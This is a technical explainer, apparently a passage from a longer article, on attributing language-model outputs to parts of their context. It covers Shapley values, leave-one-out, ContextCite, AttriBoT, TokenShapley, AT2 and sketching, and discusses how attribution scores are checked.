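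Four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and a fifth lowered it to 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi calls this effect token noise. He read the probabilities directly from the models, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

He also made ten small edits to the question, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon or "Flight" with "Option", and compared their Shapley values with that of a $150 change in one price. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the sixteen versions of the question. For the Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three quarters of the versions.

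When Mohammadi scored each word separately, the four prices and times got 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer to the main question, compared with 8.2% under an equal split among all 49 pieces. The letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B" got the largest score, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the prices. The model can't give a sensible one-letter answer without knowing which letters to choose from. In ten versions of the question, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, and every model chose it each time. Deleting a single price or time from the full prompt also had an effect several times its Shapley value, because Shapley values average over many prompts made mostly of underscores, where a lone price means little.

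Token noise therefore persists in recent models, at least in this setting. Mohammadi used short questions and turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest level. His main example is also a close choice for some of the models, which makes their answers easier to change. His results don't show how large the effect is for the biggest commercial models or for long contexts.

The noise limits how small an effect is worth interpreting. If adding a blank line changes v by 0.3, a LOO score of 0.2 could come from the layout change caused by the deletion. An analyst can measure the noise by making a few edits that preserve the prompt's meaning, then report the resulting changes in v next to the scores.

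Rewording can also reverse an effect. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 in 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question. This raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 wordings, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in the rest.

### Turning the output into a number

An analyst who can read a model's probabilities still has to choose a scale and a target. Mohammadi uses the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" to explain why the model chose one answer over a specific alternative. Blank lines shifted Gemma 4 31B's log-odds on the main question by up to 5.19, which multiplies the odds by about 180. Yet its probability of choosing the cheaper flight never exceeded one in a thousand, so hardly any user would have seen a different answer. Log-odds and log-probabilities reveal influence that hasn't yet changed the model's answer, while probabilities show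 how often the answer would change.

MExGen divides the log-probability of a response by the number of tokens in it. For a fixed response, every score is divided by the same number, so the ranking of segments doesn't change. The division matters when an analyst compares scores across responses or applies the same threshold to all of them, because a longer response has more tokens whose probabilities can fall when a segment is removed.

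Scoring a single statement instead of the whole response can change the ranking. Suppose a model writes a 50-token reply that contains the word "Tuesday". Deleting the sentence that gives the date lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces the log-probability of the reply by 2.20. Deleting a style guide doesn't affect "Tuesday" but reduces the log-probability of each of the other 49 tokens by 0.05, or 2.45 in total. The style guide therefore ranks first for the whole reply, while the sentence with the date ranks first for "Tuesday". An investigator who wants to know where the date came from should score only that word.

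*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an essay on applying older explanation methods to language models, reports that GPT-5 and Claude provide none of these probabilities and that GPT-4 and Gemini provide only those of the most likely tokens. When the probabilities are unavailable, an analyst can ask for a one-word answer many times and count how often each answer appears. With 100 samples per prompt and a probability near one half, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 0.07, so small effects can't be distinguished from noise. Mohammadi warns that requiring a structured answer format adds tokens to the prompt, so the analyst has to report the format.

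The other option is to have the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five such similarity measures with log-probability. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the segments in the same order. On news summaries by the small model DistilBART, the similarity measures correlated with each other at 0.68 to 0.95, but with log-probability at only 0.43 to 0.58. On questions answered by Flan-T5-Large, they correlated with log-probability at 0.44 to 0.47. So if several similarity measures rank the segments alike, that is weak evidence that log-probability would rank them the same way.

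Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available and BERTScore otherwise. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations better reflected how the model wrote its summary, while 35% thought the log-probability explanations did. The researchers acknowledge that this measures how convincing the explanations look.

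General similarity is a poor measure when one word matters. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday" are similar sentences, but one of them gives the user the wrong day. Checking whether the new response names the same day would be simpler and more accurate.

### When the model answers differently each time

New responses bring in randomness, and Naudot and colleagues study what this does to the Shapley axioms. With two segments, the Shapley values are:

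φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

v({1}) has a plus sign in segment 1's score and a minus sign in segment 2's, so it cancels when the analyst adds the scores. It may not cancel if the analyst runs the model again for each score, because the two runs can give different outputs. Suppose v({1, 2}) is 1, v(∅) and v({2}) are 0, and the model gives the target output from segment 1 alone on the first run but not on the second. The scores are then 1 and 1/2, which add up to 1.5, although the total effect is 1.

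Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The numbers of model calls below follow from their formulas for ten segments:

| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new response each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, one stored response per subset | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three segments | no | no | yes | up to 64 |
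| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The sliding window method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring segments at a time, keeps all the others in place, and averages each segment's scores over the windows that contain it. In the Tuesday example with windows of two, A gets 1/2, B gets 1/4 and C gets 0. The scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1, and B scores higher than C only because it is next to A.

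A "yes" entry means that an axiom holds for the observed values, but it may not hold for the model's probabilities. Naudot and colleagues prove that a segment gets 0 if adding it never changes the observed values. When the model samples its responses, the prompts with and without an irrelevant sentence get separate random responses, which often have different values. The sentence can then get a non-zero score even though it doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Storing responses doesn't prevent this, because the two prompts still have separate responses. The axioms then hold exactly for one set of stored responses, but another set would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues also warn that storing can make the model look less random than it is.

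Sampling each subset several times brings the scores closer to the model's average behaviour. Naudot and colleagues note that this doesn't restore the efficiency property if the analyst draws new samples each time a subset appears. Reusing stored averages restores it, but with 20 samples per subset, ten segments already take 20,480 calls. If the provider reveals probabilities, the analyst can avoid sampling by computing the probability of the original response under each subset.

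Naudot and colleagues also compared the variants on lists of four to ten symptoms, from which GPT-4.1 mini had to name a disease. The version with stored responses stayed closest to the version with new responses, LOO fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. Those reference scores were themselves random, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What to report with the scores

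Mohammadi asks analysts to state the segments, the reference prompt with every segment removed, the scale and the uncertainty with every set of scores. For someone else to reproduce the scores, a report needs:

- the exact model version and settings, including whether step-by-step reasoning was on
- the full prompt, with the boundaries of the segments, any groups and the text that always stayed in place
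- what replaced a missing segment, and what happened to its heading, number or tool call
- the exact target output and the formula for v, including any division by length or similarity measure
- the type of score, the number of subsets evaluated and the estimated error
- for sampled responses, the number per subset, the randomness settings and whether the analyst reused stored values
- the change in v from a few edits that preserve the meaning

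Mohammadi also advises writing down the segments and the removal method before running the model. In the Tuesday example, an analyst who chose the segments after seeing the scores could make the planted line rank first, tie or rank last.

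## How are scores estimated when there are hundreds of segments?

For a context of 200 sentences, leave-one-out takes 201 evaluations of v. Exact Shapley values take 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so an analyst has to estimate the Shapley values. With a large model, even 201 evaluations may be too much computation to explain one answer.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival, but uses a random sample of the orders:

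1. Evaluate v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a random order of the segments.
3. Starting from the empty context, add the segments in that order, evaluate v after each addition, and credit each segment with the change.
4. Repeat this for m orders and average each segment's credits.

The order determines only which segments are present at each step. In the prompt, they always appear in their original sequence. With 200 segments, each order takes 199 new evaluations, because all orders share the empty and the full context. The credits within any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates also add up to exactly that total, even when each one is inaccurate.

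The standard error of a segment's estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of its credit across orders and m is the number of orders sampled. In the Tuesday example, the planted line A gets a credit of 1 in two thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so σ is 0.47. A hundred orders give a standard error of 0.047, and reducing it to 0.0047 takes 10,000 orders. With 200 segments, a hundred orders require 19,902 evaluations.

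A sample of a hundred orders is enough to find one dominant segment but not to rank the others. If the total effect is 1, the average Shapley value among 200 segments is only 0.005. A segment might have this value because it produces the whole effect in one order out of 200, and a sample of a hundred orders would miss that effect 61% of the time. For the same reason, a given segment usually won't come last in any of the hundred orders, so the estimate won't include its leave-one-out comparison.

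Random orders have a guarantee that assumes almost nothing about the model. If every credit lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that about 450 orders put all 200 estimates within 0.1 of the true values with 95% probability, though this requires about 90,000 evaluations.

### Shapley values from a regression

A second approach fits a simple surrogate model to the values of v observed for different subsets. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used version for classifiers. It removes random sets of features, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model with one weight per feature. Altered inputs that are more similar to the original count more in the fit, so the weights describe the classifier's behaviour near the original input. Whoever designs the explanation chooses the similarity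 measure by rule of thumb.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, replaces the rule of thumb with a formula that makes the weights equal to the Shapley values. The regression looks for a baseline b and one score wᵢ per segment that minimise

Σ π(S) × [v(S) − b − the sum of wᵢ over the segments in S]²

where the sum runs over all subsets S and each subset counts with the weight

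π(S) = (n − 1) / [number of subsets of size |S| × |S| × (n − |S|)]

The denominator is zero for the empty and full contexts, so their weights are infinite and the fit has to reproduce both values exactly. The scores therefore add up to the total effect.

In the Tuesday example, b is 0 and the three scores add up to 1. B and C are interchangeable, so they get the same score, x, and A gets 1 − 2x. The six remaining subsets each have weight 1/3. The fit is off by 2x for A alone, by x for each of B, C, {A, B} and {A, C}, and by 1 − 2x for {B, C}. The squared errors add up to 12x² − 4x + 1, which is smallest at x = 1/6. This gives A a score of 2/3, and all three scores match the Shapley values.

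KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values only when it includes every subset. With 200 segments the analyst evaluates only a sample of subsets, so the scores have sampling error. Each evaluation helps estimate all 200 scores, but an ordinary regression can't determine 200 scores from fewer than about 200 different subsets. KernelSHAP in this form therefore needs at least about as many evaluations as leave-one-out.

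### ContextCite: 32 random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets by with fewer runs than there are segments by assuming that most segments don't matter. It works as follows:

1. For each run, flip a fair coin for every sentence in the context and delete the sentences that come up tails.
2. Feed the original response back to the model with the shortened context, and record the probability p of the response or of the one statement under study.
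3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A sum of weights can easily fall below 0 or rise above 1, which a probability can't, while log-odds have no such limits.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fit is a lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
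5. Read each sentence's weight as its score.

A weight of 3 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 20 when about half of the other sentences are missing. For a long response, the probability p is so small that its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal. Each run also gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same runs are enough to score every statement in it.

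Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 removals. They attributed statements by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The texts averaged 166 sentences for questions about whole Wikipedia articles, 42 for HotpotQA questions and 32 for news articles to summarise. The researchers measured how far log-probability fell after they deleted the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention scores, gradient scores, text similarity and leave-one-out across the datasets. In one example, it scored 98 sentences using 32 removals.

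In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured ContextCite's accuracy with different numbers of removals. For each of 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages, they compared the five sentences that ContextCite ranked highest with the labelled location of the answer. Increasing the number of removals from 8 to 64 raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.329 to 0.405, but increasing it to 256 raised the score only to 0.412.

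In theory, so few removals can be enough because a lasso needs a number of random removals proportional to k × log n if the response depends on k of n sentences and their effects add up. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 with the same k only doubles that number. To support the assumption that k is small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count the sentences whose deletion changes a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and they usually find few. However, they delete one sentence at a time, so the count leaves out any sentence that has a copy elsewhere in the context.

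The assumption also holds less well for words than for sentences. On DROP questions with single words as segments, ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of random removals less accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### When ContextCite's weights differ from Shapley values

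ContextCite and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to v, but they emphasise subsets of different sizes. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so with 200 sentences it keeps between 86 and 114 of them 96% of the time. KernelSHAP puts only 5% of its finite weight on subsets of those sizes, and 17% on subsets that contain exactly one sentence or all but one.

Without the lasso penalty, and with every subset included, ContextCite's weight for a segment is the equally weighted average of its marginal contributions over all sets of the other segments. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. In the Tuesday example, on the original scale from 0 to 1, it is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. These add up to 1.25, although the total effect is 1.

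The Harsanyi dividends from the section on interactions show exactly when the two kinds of score differ. The Shapley value gives each member of a set of t segments 1/t of the set's dividend, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. These shares are equal for single segments and pairs, so the scores agree if no interaction involves more than two segments. For larger sets, the Banzhaf share is smaller. The gap becomes large when a context contains several copies of a line and any one copy is enough to produce the output:

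| Copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley value of each copy | Banzhaf value of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

If a coin flip decides whether to delete each of ten copies, all ten are deleted in one of every 1,024 runs on average. A sample of 32 runs has a 97% chance of including no such run. In that case, the output never changes, and ContextCite gives every copy a score of 0, as leave-one-out does.

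Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and advise users to hold back a few removals from the fit to test its predictions. This test catches many bad fits, but it would probably miss this one. The held-back removals, like those used for fitting, would almost certainly leave a copy of the information in place, so the model would predict their results perfectly.

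The log-odds scale and the penalty also make ContextCite's weights differ from Shapley values. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so a segment with a small effect may score 0. SPEX and ProxySPEX, which add terms for combinations of segments, avoid some of these problems but need many more model calls.

ContextCite's scores are not necessarily worse for differing from Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of sparse model with KernelSHAP's weights, and deleting its top-ranked sentences lowered the log-probability of the response less than deleting ContextCite's, especially when there were few removals. This test measures whether a method finds influential sentences, not how close its scores are to the exact Shapley values.

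### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, estimates leave-one-out scores with less computation. It combines several techniques, which an analyst can also use separately.

One method avoids repeated computation without changing the scores, apart from rounding. For each token, a language model computes internal numbers called keys and values, which it uses to carry information from that token to later ones. They depend only on the token itself and the text before it. If the analyst deletes the 150th of 200 segments, the keys and values for the first 149 are the same as in the full context, so the program can store and reuse them. Over 200 deletions, this reduces the number of segments the model must process from 200 × 199 = 39,800 to 19,900. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice, less than the factor of 2 these counts suggest.

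Scoring large units first, as MExGen does, also reduces computation. AttriBoT scores whole paragraphs, keeps only the highest-scoring ones and computes leave-one-out scores for the sentences in the shortened context. If the 200 sentences form 20 equal paragraphs and the analyst keeps two, this takes 42 evaluations, half of them on a tenth of the text. The total computation is about a tenth of the original. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so a paragraph with a low score rarely contained an important sentence.

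Repeated facts cause the same problem here as in MExGen. They also cause a second problem when the first stage keeps only one of two paragraphs that state the same fact. The sentence stating that fact then gets a high score in the shortened context, even though deleting it from the full context changes nothing.

The most effective way to reduce computation is to calculate the scores with a proxy model, which is smaller than the model that wrote the response. The program feeds the proxy the large model's response and measures how the probability of that text changes when segments are removed, so the proxy doesn't have to write the same response itself. Liu and colleagues found that sentence scores from Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8B Llama model and 0.88 with those from a 1B Llama model.

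An analyst can also score every segment with the proxy, then rescore only the highest-ranked ones with the large model. Liu and colleagues found that the ten sentences the 8B model ranked highest included 85% of the sentences that had outstandingly high scores under the 70B model.

With all its speedups combined, AttriBoT was more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues tested it on three question-answering datasets, using 70B and 72B models as targets. At every level of compute, some version of AttriBoT recovered the outstanding segments at least as well as the alternatives, which included ContextCite, attention, gradients and text similarity.

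In this comparison, leave-one-out scores were the correct answer by definition, so ContextCite scored lower wherever it measured something else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found ContextCite ahead on their own tests. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that an analyst should approximate leave-one-out to learn the effect of single deletions and fit a surrogate to predict the effect of larger removals.

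The proxy results come from ordinary questions and models of the same family, so they may not hold for an attack. If the large model follows a planted instruction that the small one ignores or has learned to resist, the small model's scores could miss the text that mattered. An investigator can reduce this risk by checking the top candidates on the model that wrote the response.

### Scores that need no removals

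TokenShapley computes exact Shapley values in a fraction of the usual time by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each token in the context, Xiao and colleagues store the token and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of the words before it. To explain a word in the response, they embed the text that led up to it and find the K stored entries with the most similar embeddings. These entries vote on the next word. The value function v(S) is 1 if the entries in S vote for the word the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

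Entries far from the query rarely affect the vote. For nearby entries, an algorithm can count the subsets in which each entry would change the result, without listing every subset. For a context of n tokens, this takes time proportional to n². Xiao and colleagues set K to 1, which makes the time proportional to n.

For example, suppose K = 1 and the context has only three entries. The word the model wrote follows the nearest and farthest entries, and a different word follows the middle one. The nearest entry present always decides the vote.

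| Entry | When it changes the vote | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, right word | Whenever it arrives, unless only the farthest entry is present | 5/6 |
| Middle, wrong word | Turns a right vote wrong if only the farthest entry is present | −1/6 |
| Farthest, right word | Only if it arrives first | 1/3 |

The scores are exact and add up to 1, but they describe the vote, not the language model. In the Tuesday example without the planted line, a model can infer the answer from the dinner on Monday. But the context doesn't contain the word "Tuesday", so no entry can vote for it and TokenShapley gives B and C scores of 0. When the planted line is present, it gets the credit because it contains the word, whether or not the model followed it.

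The results fit this limitation. TokenShapley is good at finding supporting text. On two datasets in which people had marked the passage that supports each key word, it found the right passage for 93% and 82% of the examples with Llama 3, compared with 84% and 71% for a method based on similar internal representations. But ContextCite with 64 removals did better than TokenShapley when the test measured the model's own behaviour. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the top-ranked text and measured how much the log-probability fell. With Llama 3, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with 8 removals and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64.

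Another way to avoid removals is to learn to predict their effects. Adding up a model's attention weights gives scores of uneven quality, because many of its hundreds of attention heads have little to do with the content of the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which treats each head's attention to a segment as a separate feature and learns to combine these features to predict the effect of removing the segment. AT2 can then give little weight to heads whose attention does little to help predict that effect.

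Learning how to combine the attention heads requires examples in which the effect of removing segments has been measured. After that, the attention weights from a single run are enough to score every segment. The paper reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that need much more computation, and also uses AT2 to attribute outputs to a model's earlier reasoning. The scores are still predictions. A combination learned from ordinary documents may be less reliable on text designed to manipulate the model, because the heads could behave differently on such text.

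### Estimating every leave-one-out score with a known error

Groups, proxies and learned combinations work well in tests, but none has a proven limit on its error. Liaw and colleagues prove such a limit for leave-one-out scores, under an assumption about the model that they call stability.

They start by letting each segment fade out gradually. Segment i gets a number wᵢ, which is 0 when the segment is fully present and 1 when it is gone, and φ(w) is the value of the output at a given setting of these numbers. With all of them at 0, φ equals v(N). With only wᵢ at 1, it equals v(N∖{i}). A Taylor series predicts the second value from measurements at the full context:

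v(N∖{i}) = v(N) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …

Here aᵢ is the slope of φ as segment i begins to fade, bᵢᵢ describes how that slope changes as the segment fades further, and the later terms describe finer changes. One backward pass through the model, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the slopes for all segments. Gradient scores use only these slopes, so they can underestimate the effect of a deletion. The other terms are harder to compute. For 200 segments, the second-order coefficients bᵢⱼ form a table of 40,000 numbers, and the third-order coefficients form a table of 8 million.

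Leave-one-out needs only the diagonal of each table, and random numbers can isolate it. Each segment j gets a random sign gⱼ, either +1 or −1. A single pass can then compute the sum of bᵢⱼ × gⱼ over all j for every segment i at once. Multiplying this sum by gᵢ gives bᵢᵢ plus the terms bᵢⱼ × gᵢ × gⱼ for the other segments. Because the signs are random, these extra terms average out to zero over repeated passes, leaving bᵢᵢ. Liaw and colleagues, who call each such pass a sketch, use random complex numbers instead of signs because their method also has to work for the higher-order terms.

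If a segment interacts strongly with others, the extra terms are large and make its estimate noisy. The algorithm therefore estimates how noisy each score is. It runs real deletions for the noisiest segments and uses the sketches for the rest.

Stability limits how many noisy segments there can be by requiring the coefficients of the Taylor series to shrink quickly. The size of the coefficients of order r is the square root of the sum of their squares. A function is stable if, for every B > 0, this size is at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) is a number that doesn't grow with the length of the context. With B = 4, the size is at most α(4)/16 for the second-order coefficients and α(4)/64 for the third-order ones. Because the limit applies to all segments together, only a few of them can have strong effects or interactions.

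For stable functions, Liaw and colleagues show that O(√log(1/ε)/ε) evaluations are enough to estimate all leave-one-out values to an error proportional to ε with 99% probability. The O means that the formula gives the number up to a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on n, so in principle a context of a million tokens takes no more evaluations than one of a hundred thousand. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 multiplies the number by about 14. An earlier technique that Sam Gunn developed for training data would need about 100 times as many, and somewhat more for longer contexts.

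With the constants in the proof, ε = 1/16 and 99% confidence require about 19,500 evaluations, each of which takes more compute than a normal run. When a context has fewer segments than that, the algorithm deletes them one at a time instead. It therefore saves no compute for 200 segments, although fewer sketches than the proof requires may work well in practice.

The error also depends on α(4), which an analyst doesn't know in advance. Suppose the Tuesday example fades out in the simplest way, with φ = 1 − w_A w_B − w_A w_C + w_A w_B w_C. Then α(4) is about 26, and ε = 1/16 guarantees only that the error is below 1.6, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1. A few strong interactions can weaken the guarantee this much, even though the function is stable.

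Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No method that uses only the model's value, its slopes and their derivatives at chosen settings can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions that contain only second-order terms, for which finding the leave-one-out values amounts to finding the diagonal of an unknown table. A method that uses the structure of the network in some other way might still be faster.

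Someone who can only send text to a model can't use this technique, because a prompt either includes a sentence or leaves it out. The algorithm also needs slopes and higher derivatives, and computing them requires the model's weights. Liaw and colleagues implement fading inside the attention mechanism, where they multiply the share of attention that each head can give a token by 1 − wᵢ and rescale the rest. At wᵢ = 1, this is the same as attention masking. They note that other ways of fading a token may not satisfy stability.

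Their experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a prompt with 12 short news items. The question was what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh item contained the answer, blue. Deleting that item had the largest effect, as expected. Because the item had already ranked first by slope, they measured its effect exactly, kept it in the prompt and sketched the other eleven items, with eight sketches in each of 128 trials.

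The estimated size of the coefficients fell with each successive order across the four they measured, which is consistent with stability. But stability concerns all orders, and they measured this decline with the most influential item held in place. With the same number of sketches, their estimates varied less than those from an adaptation of Gunn's technique. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that direct deletion may be faster for 12 items. Nobody has yet shown that large models on long contexts are stable enough for the method to be useful.

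### Comparing the methods

In the table, n is the number of segments, and an evaluation is one run of the model on a shortened or partly masked context. Methods that need response probabilities can use repeated sampling instead, but this takes much more computation.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Evaluations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct leave-one-out | Leave-one-out scores | Response probabilities | n + 1 | Exact |
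| Random orders | Shapley values | Response probabilities | n − 1 per order, plus 2 | Error falls with the square root of the number of orders |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley values | Response probabilities | Analyst's choice, at least about n without a sparsity penalty | Exact with all subsets |
| ContextCite | Effect of each segment with about half of the others missing | Response probabilities | 32–256 in the tests | Few removals are enough if few segments matter and their effects add up |
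| AttriBoT, cache only | Leave-one-out scores | Control over the running model | n + 1, with about half the computation | Exact apart from rounding |
| AttriBoT, groups and proxies | Leave-one-out scores | A smaller related model, or the model itself | Fewer or cheaper than n + 1 | None |
| TokenShapley | Shapley values of a vote among similar passages | Embeddings of the text | No removals | Exact for the vote, none for the language model |
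| AT2 | Effects of removal | Attention weights | One run, after training on measured removals | None |
| Sketching | Leave-one-out values with attention masking | Weights, derivatives and attention masks | O(√log(1/ε)/ε), or n if that is fewer | Error of at most ε × α(4) with high probability, if the model is stable |

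## How can an attribution be checked?

An analyst can compare estimated Shapley values with exact ones only when there are few segments. Even exact scores can't be checked directly, because there is no independent record of which text the model relied on. Researchers therefore test whether the scores correctly describe how the model behaves when someone changes the context.

### Four common tests

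To measure the top-k log-probability drop, an analyst deletes the k highest-scoring segments together and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls. A larger drop means the method found more influential text.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from research on training data, tests the scores of all the segments instead of the top few. The analyst deletes several new random sets of segments and, each time, adds up the scores of the segments that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums, which serve as predictions, and the actual probabilities of the response given the shortened contexts. It is 1 if both put the contexts in the same order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

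A less idealised version of the Tuesday example shows how both work. The planted line A is nearly enough for the answer, B and C are nearly as good together, and the model occasionally guesses. The probability of "Tuesday" is 0.95 with all three segments, 0.91 with A and C, and 0.05 with B alone or with nothing. Method X gives A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1.5, and method Y gives them 1, 3 and 2.5. Suppose the random deletions leave these four contexts:

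| What remains | Actual probability | Sum of X's scores | Sum of Y's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.92 | 5 | 4 |
| A | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.80 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

X's predictions have only the two middle contexts in the wrong order, so its LDS is 0.8. Y's LDS is 0. (The formula is 1 − 6D/(m³ − m), where m is the number of contexts and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is 2 for X and 10 for Y.)

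| Segments deleted | Drop for X | Drop for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | log 0.95 − log 0.80 = 0.17 | log 0.95 − log 0.91 = 0.04 |
| Top 2 | log 0.95 − log 0.05 = 2.94 | log 0.95 − log 0.90 = 0.05 |

X does better on both tests, but with k = 1 the difference is small because B and C can replace A. If ten copies of a line are each enough to produce the answer, a method that correctly ranks all ten first still gets a top-5 drop of zero, because the other five remain. Multiplying all of X's scores by ten would leave both results unchanged, so neither test shows whether a score of 3 is large enough to act on.

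In a recovery test, the analyst keeps only the top segments and deletes the rest. X's top segment, A, recovers 94% of the probability that the full context adds, and Y's top segment, B, recovers none. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) combines a similar test with a removal test, and rescales the log-likelihoods relative to the full prompt and the empty context. It found that the removal results were limited for every method because models can write plausible text from memory. Memory also weakens the recovery test, because the context adds little if the model can already produce the output without it.

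An analyst can also plant a sentence in the prompt and check whether the method gives it a high score. The sentence should make the model give an answer that it doesn't otherwise give, and the analyst must confirm this by running the model with and without it. The analyst then knows which segment the method should identify. But this establishes the role of only one segment, usually a very influential one, so a method could identify a blatant instruction every time and still misrank ordinary passages.

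### Judging removal by more removal

The log-probability drop and the LDS both evaluate removal scores by removing more text. Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that such a test is itself an attribution method. For example, deleting one segment and measuring the drop is leave-one-out. In their view, a good result shows only that two attribution methods agree.

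They demonstrated the problem on a film-review classifier with three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE blanks out the other words. The table shows how each method scored when the test altered the text in each of these ways. Higher scores are better, but they can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
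|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it, so a researcher can choose the winner by choosing the test.

The same pattern appears in newer work on context attribution. Trinh and colleagues ran four methods on five datasets with three models. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random deletions, had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in 12 of them. In the other three, all with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite did better, by 64.2 to 38.9 in one case. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on top-1 drop, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts missed the most influential segments or the two methods didn't run under the same conditions.

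A researcher can get a good score on standard removal and recovery tests without using an attribution method. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that these tests depend only on how a method ranks the segments, and that each score is a sum of the effects of removing or restoring the top segment, the top two, the top three and so on. A program can therefore search directly for the ranking with the best score, building rankings one segment at a time and keeping only the most promising partial ones.

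A developer who plans to delete passages needs to predict what deletion will do, and new deletions are a fair test of that prediction. Ju and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should use deletion tests to compare methods therefore seems too strong. But it is circular to take a good result as evidence that removal is the right way to define influence, or that the top segment is the one the model used.

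Ju and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system built by other researchers that recognises altered inputs and passes them to an unrelated model. Deletion scores and deletion tests would agree perfectly about the unrelated model, but neither would show how the system handles complete inputs. Ordinary models don't redirect inputs this way, but they may still behave unusually when large parts of the input are missing. *F-Fidelity* (2024) calls this a significant limitation of evaluation by removal, and the same limitation applies to removal scores.

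*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a check that doesn't involve removal. It replaces the model's weights with random numbers and computes the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't be explaining that model. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, fails this check. Text-similarity scores computed by a separate program would also fail, because for a fixed response they don't depend on the language model. The check can only rule methods out, since a method like leave-one-out passes almost automatically because changing the weights changes v.

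### Faithful to the model or convincing to a reader?

Many evaluations compare attributions with passages that people have marked as the evidence. This measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look wrong to a person. Ju and colleagues trained a small model to 65.7% accuracy on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the documents and answer options, the model chose the same option as before in 64.0% of cases. In those cases, a method that gives the question a low score may be describing the model correctly, even though a person would consider the question essential.

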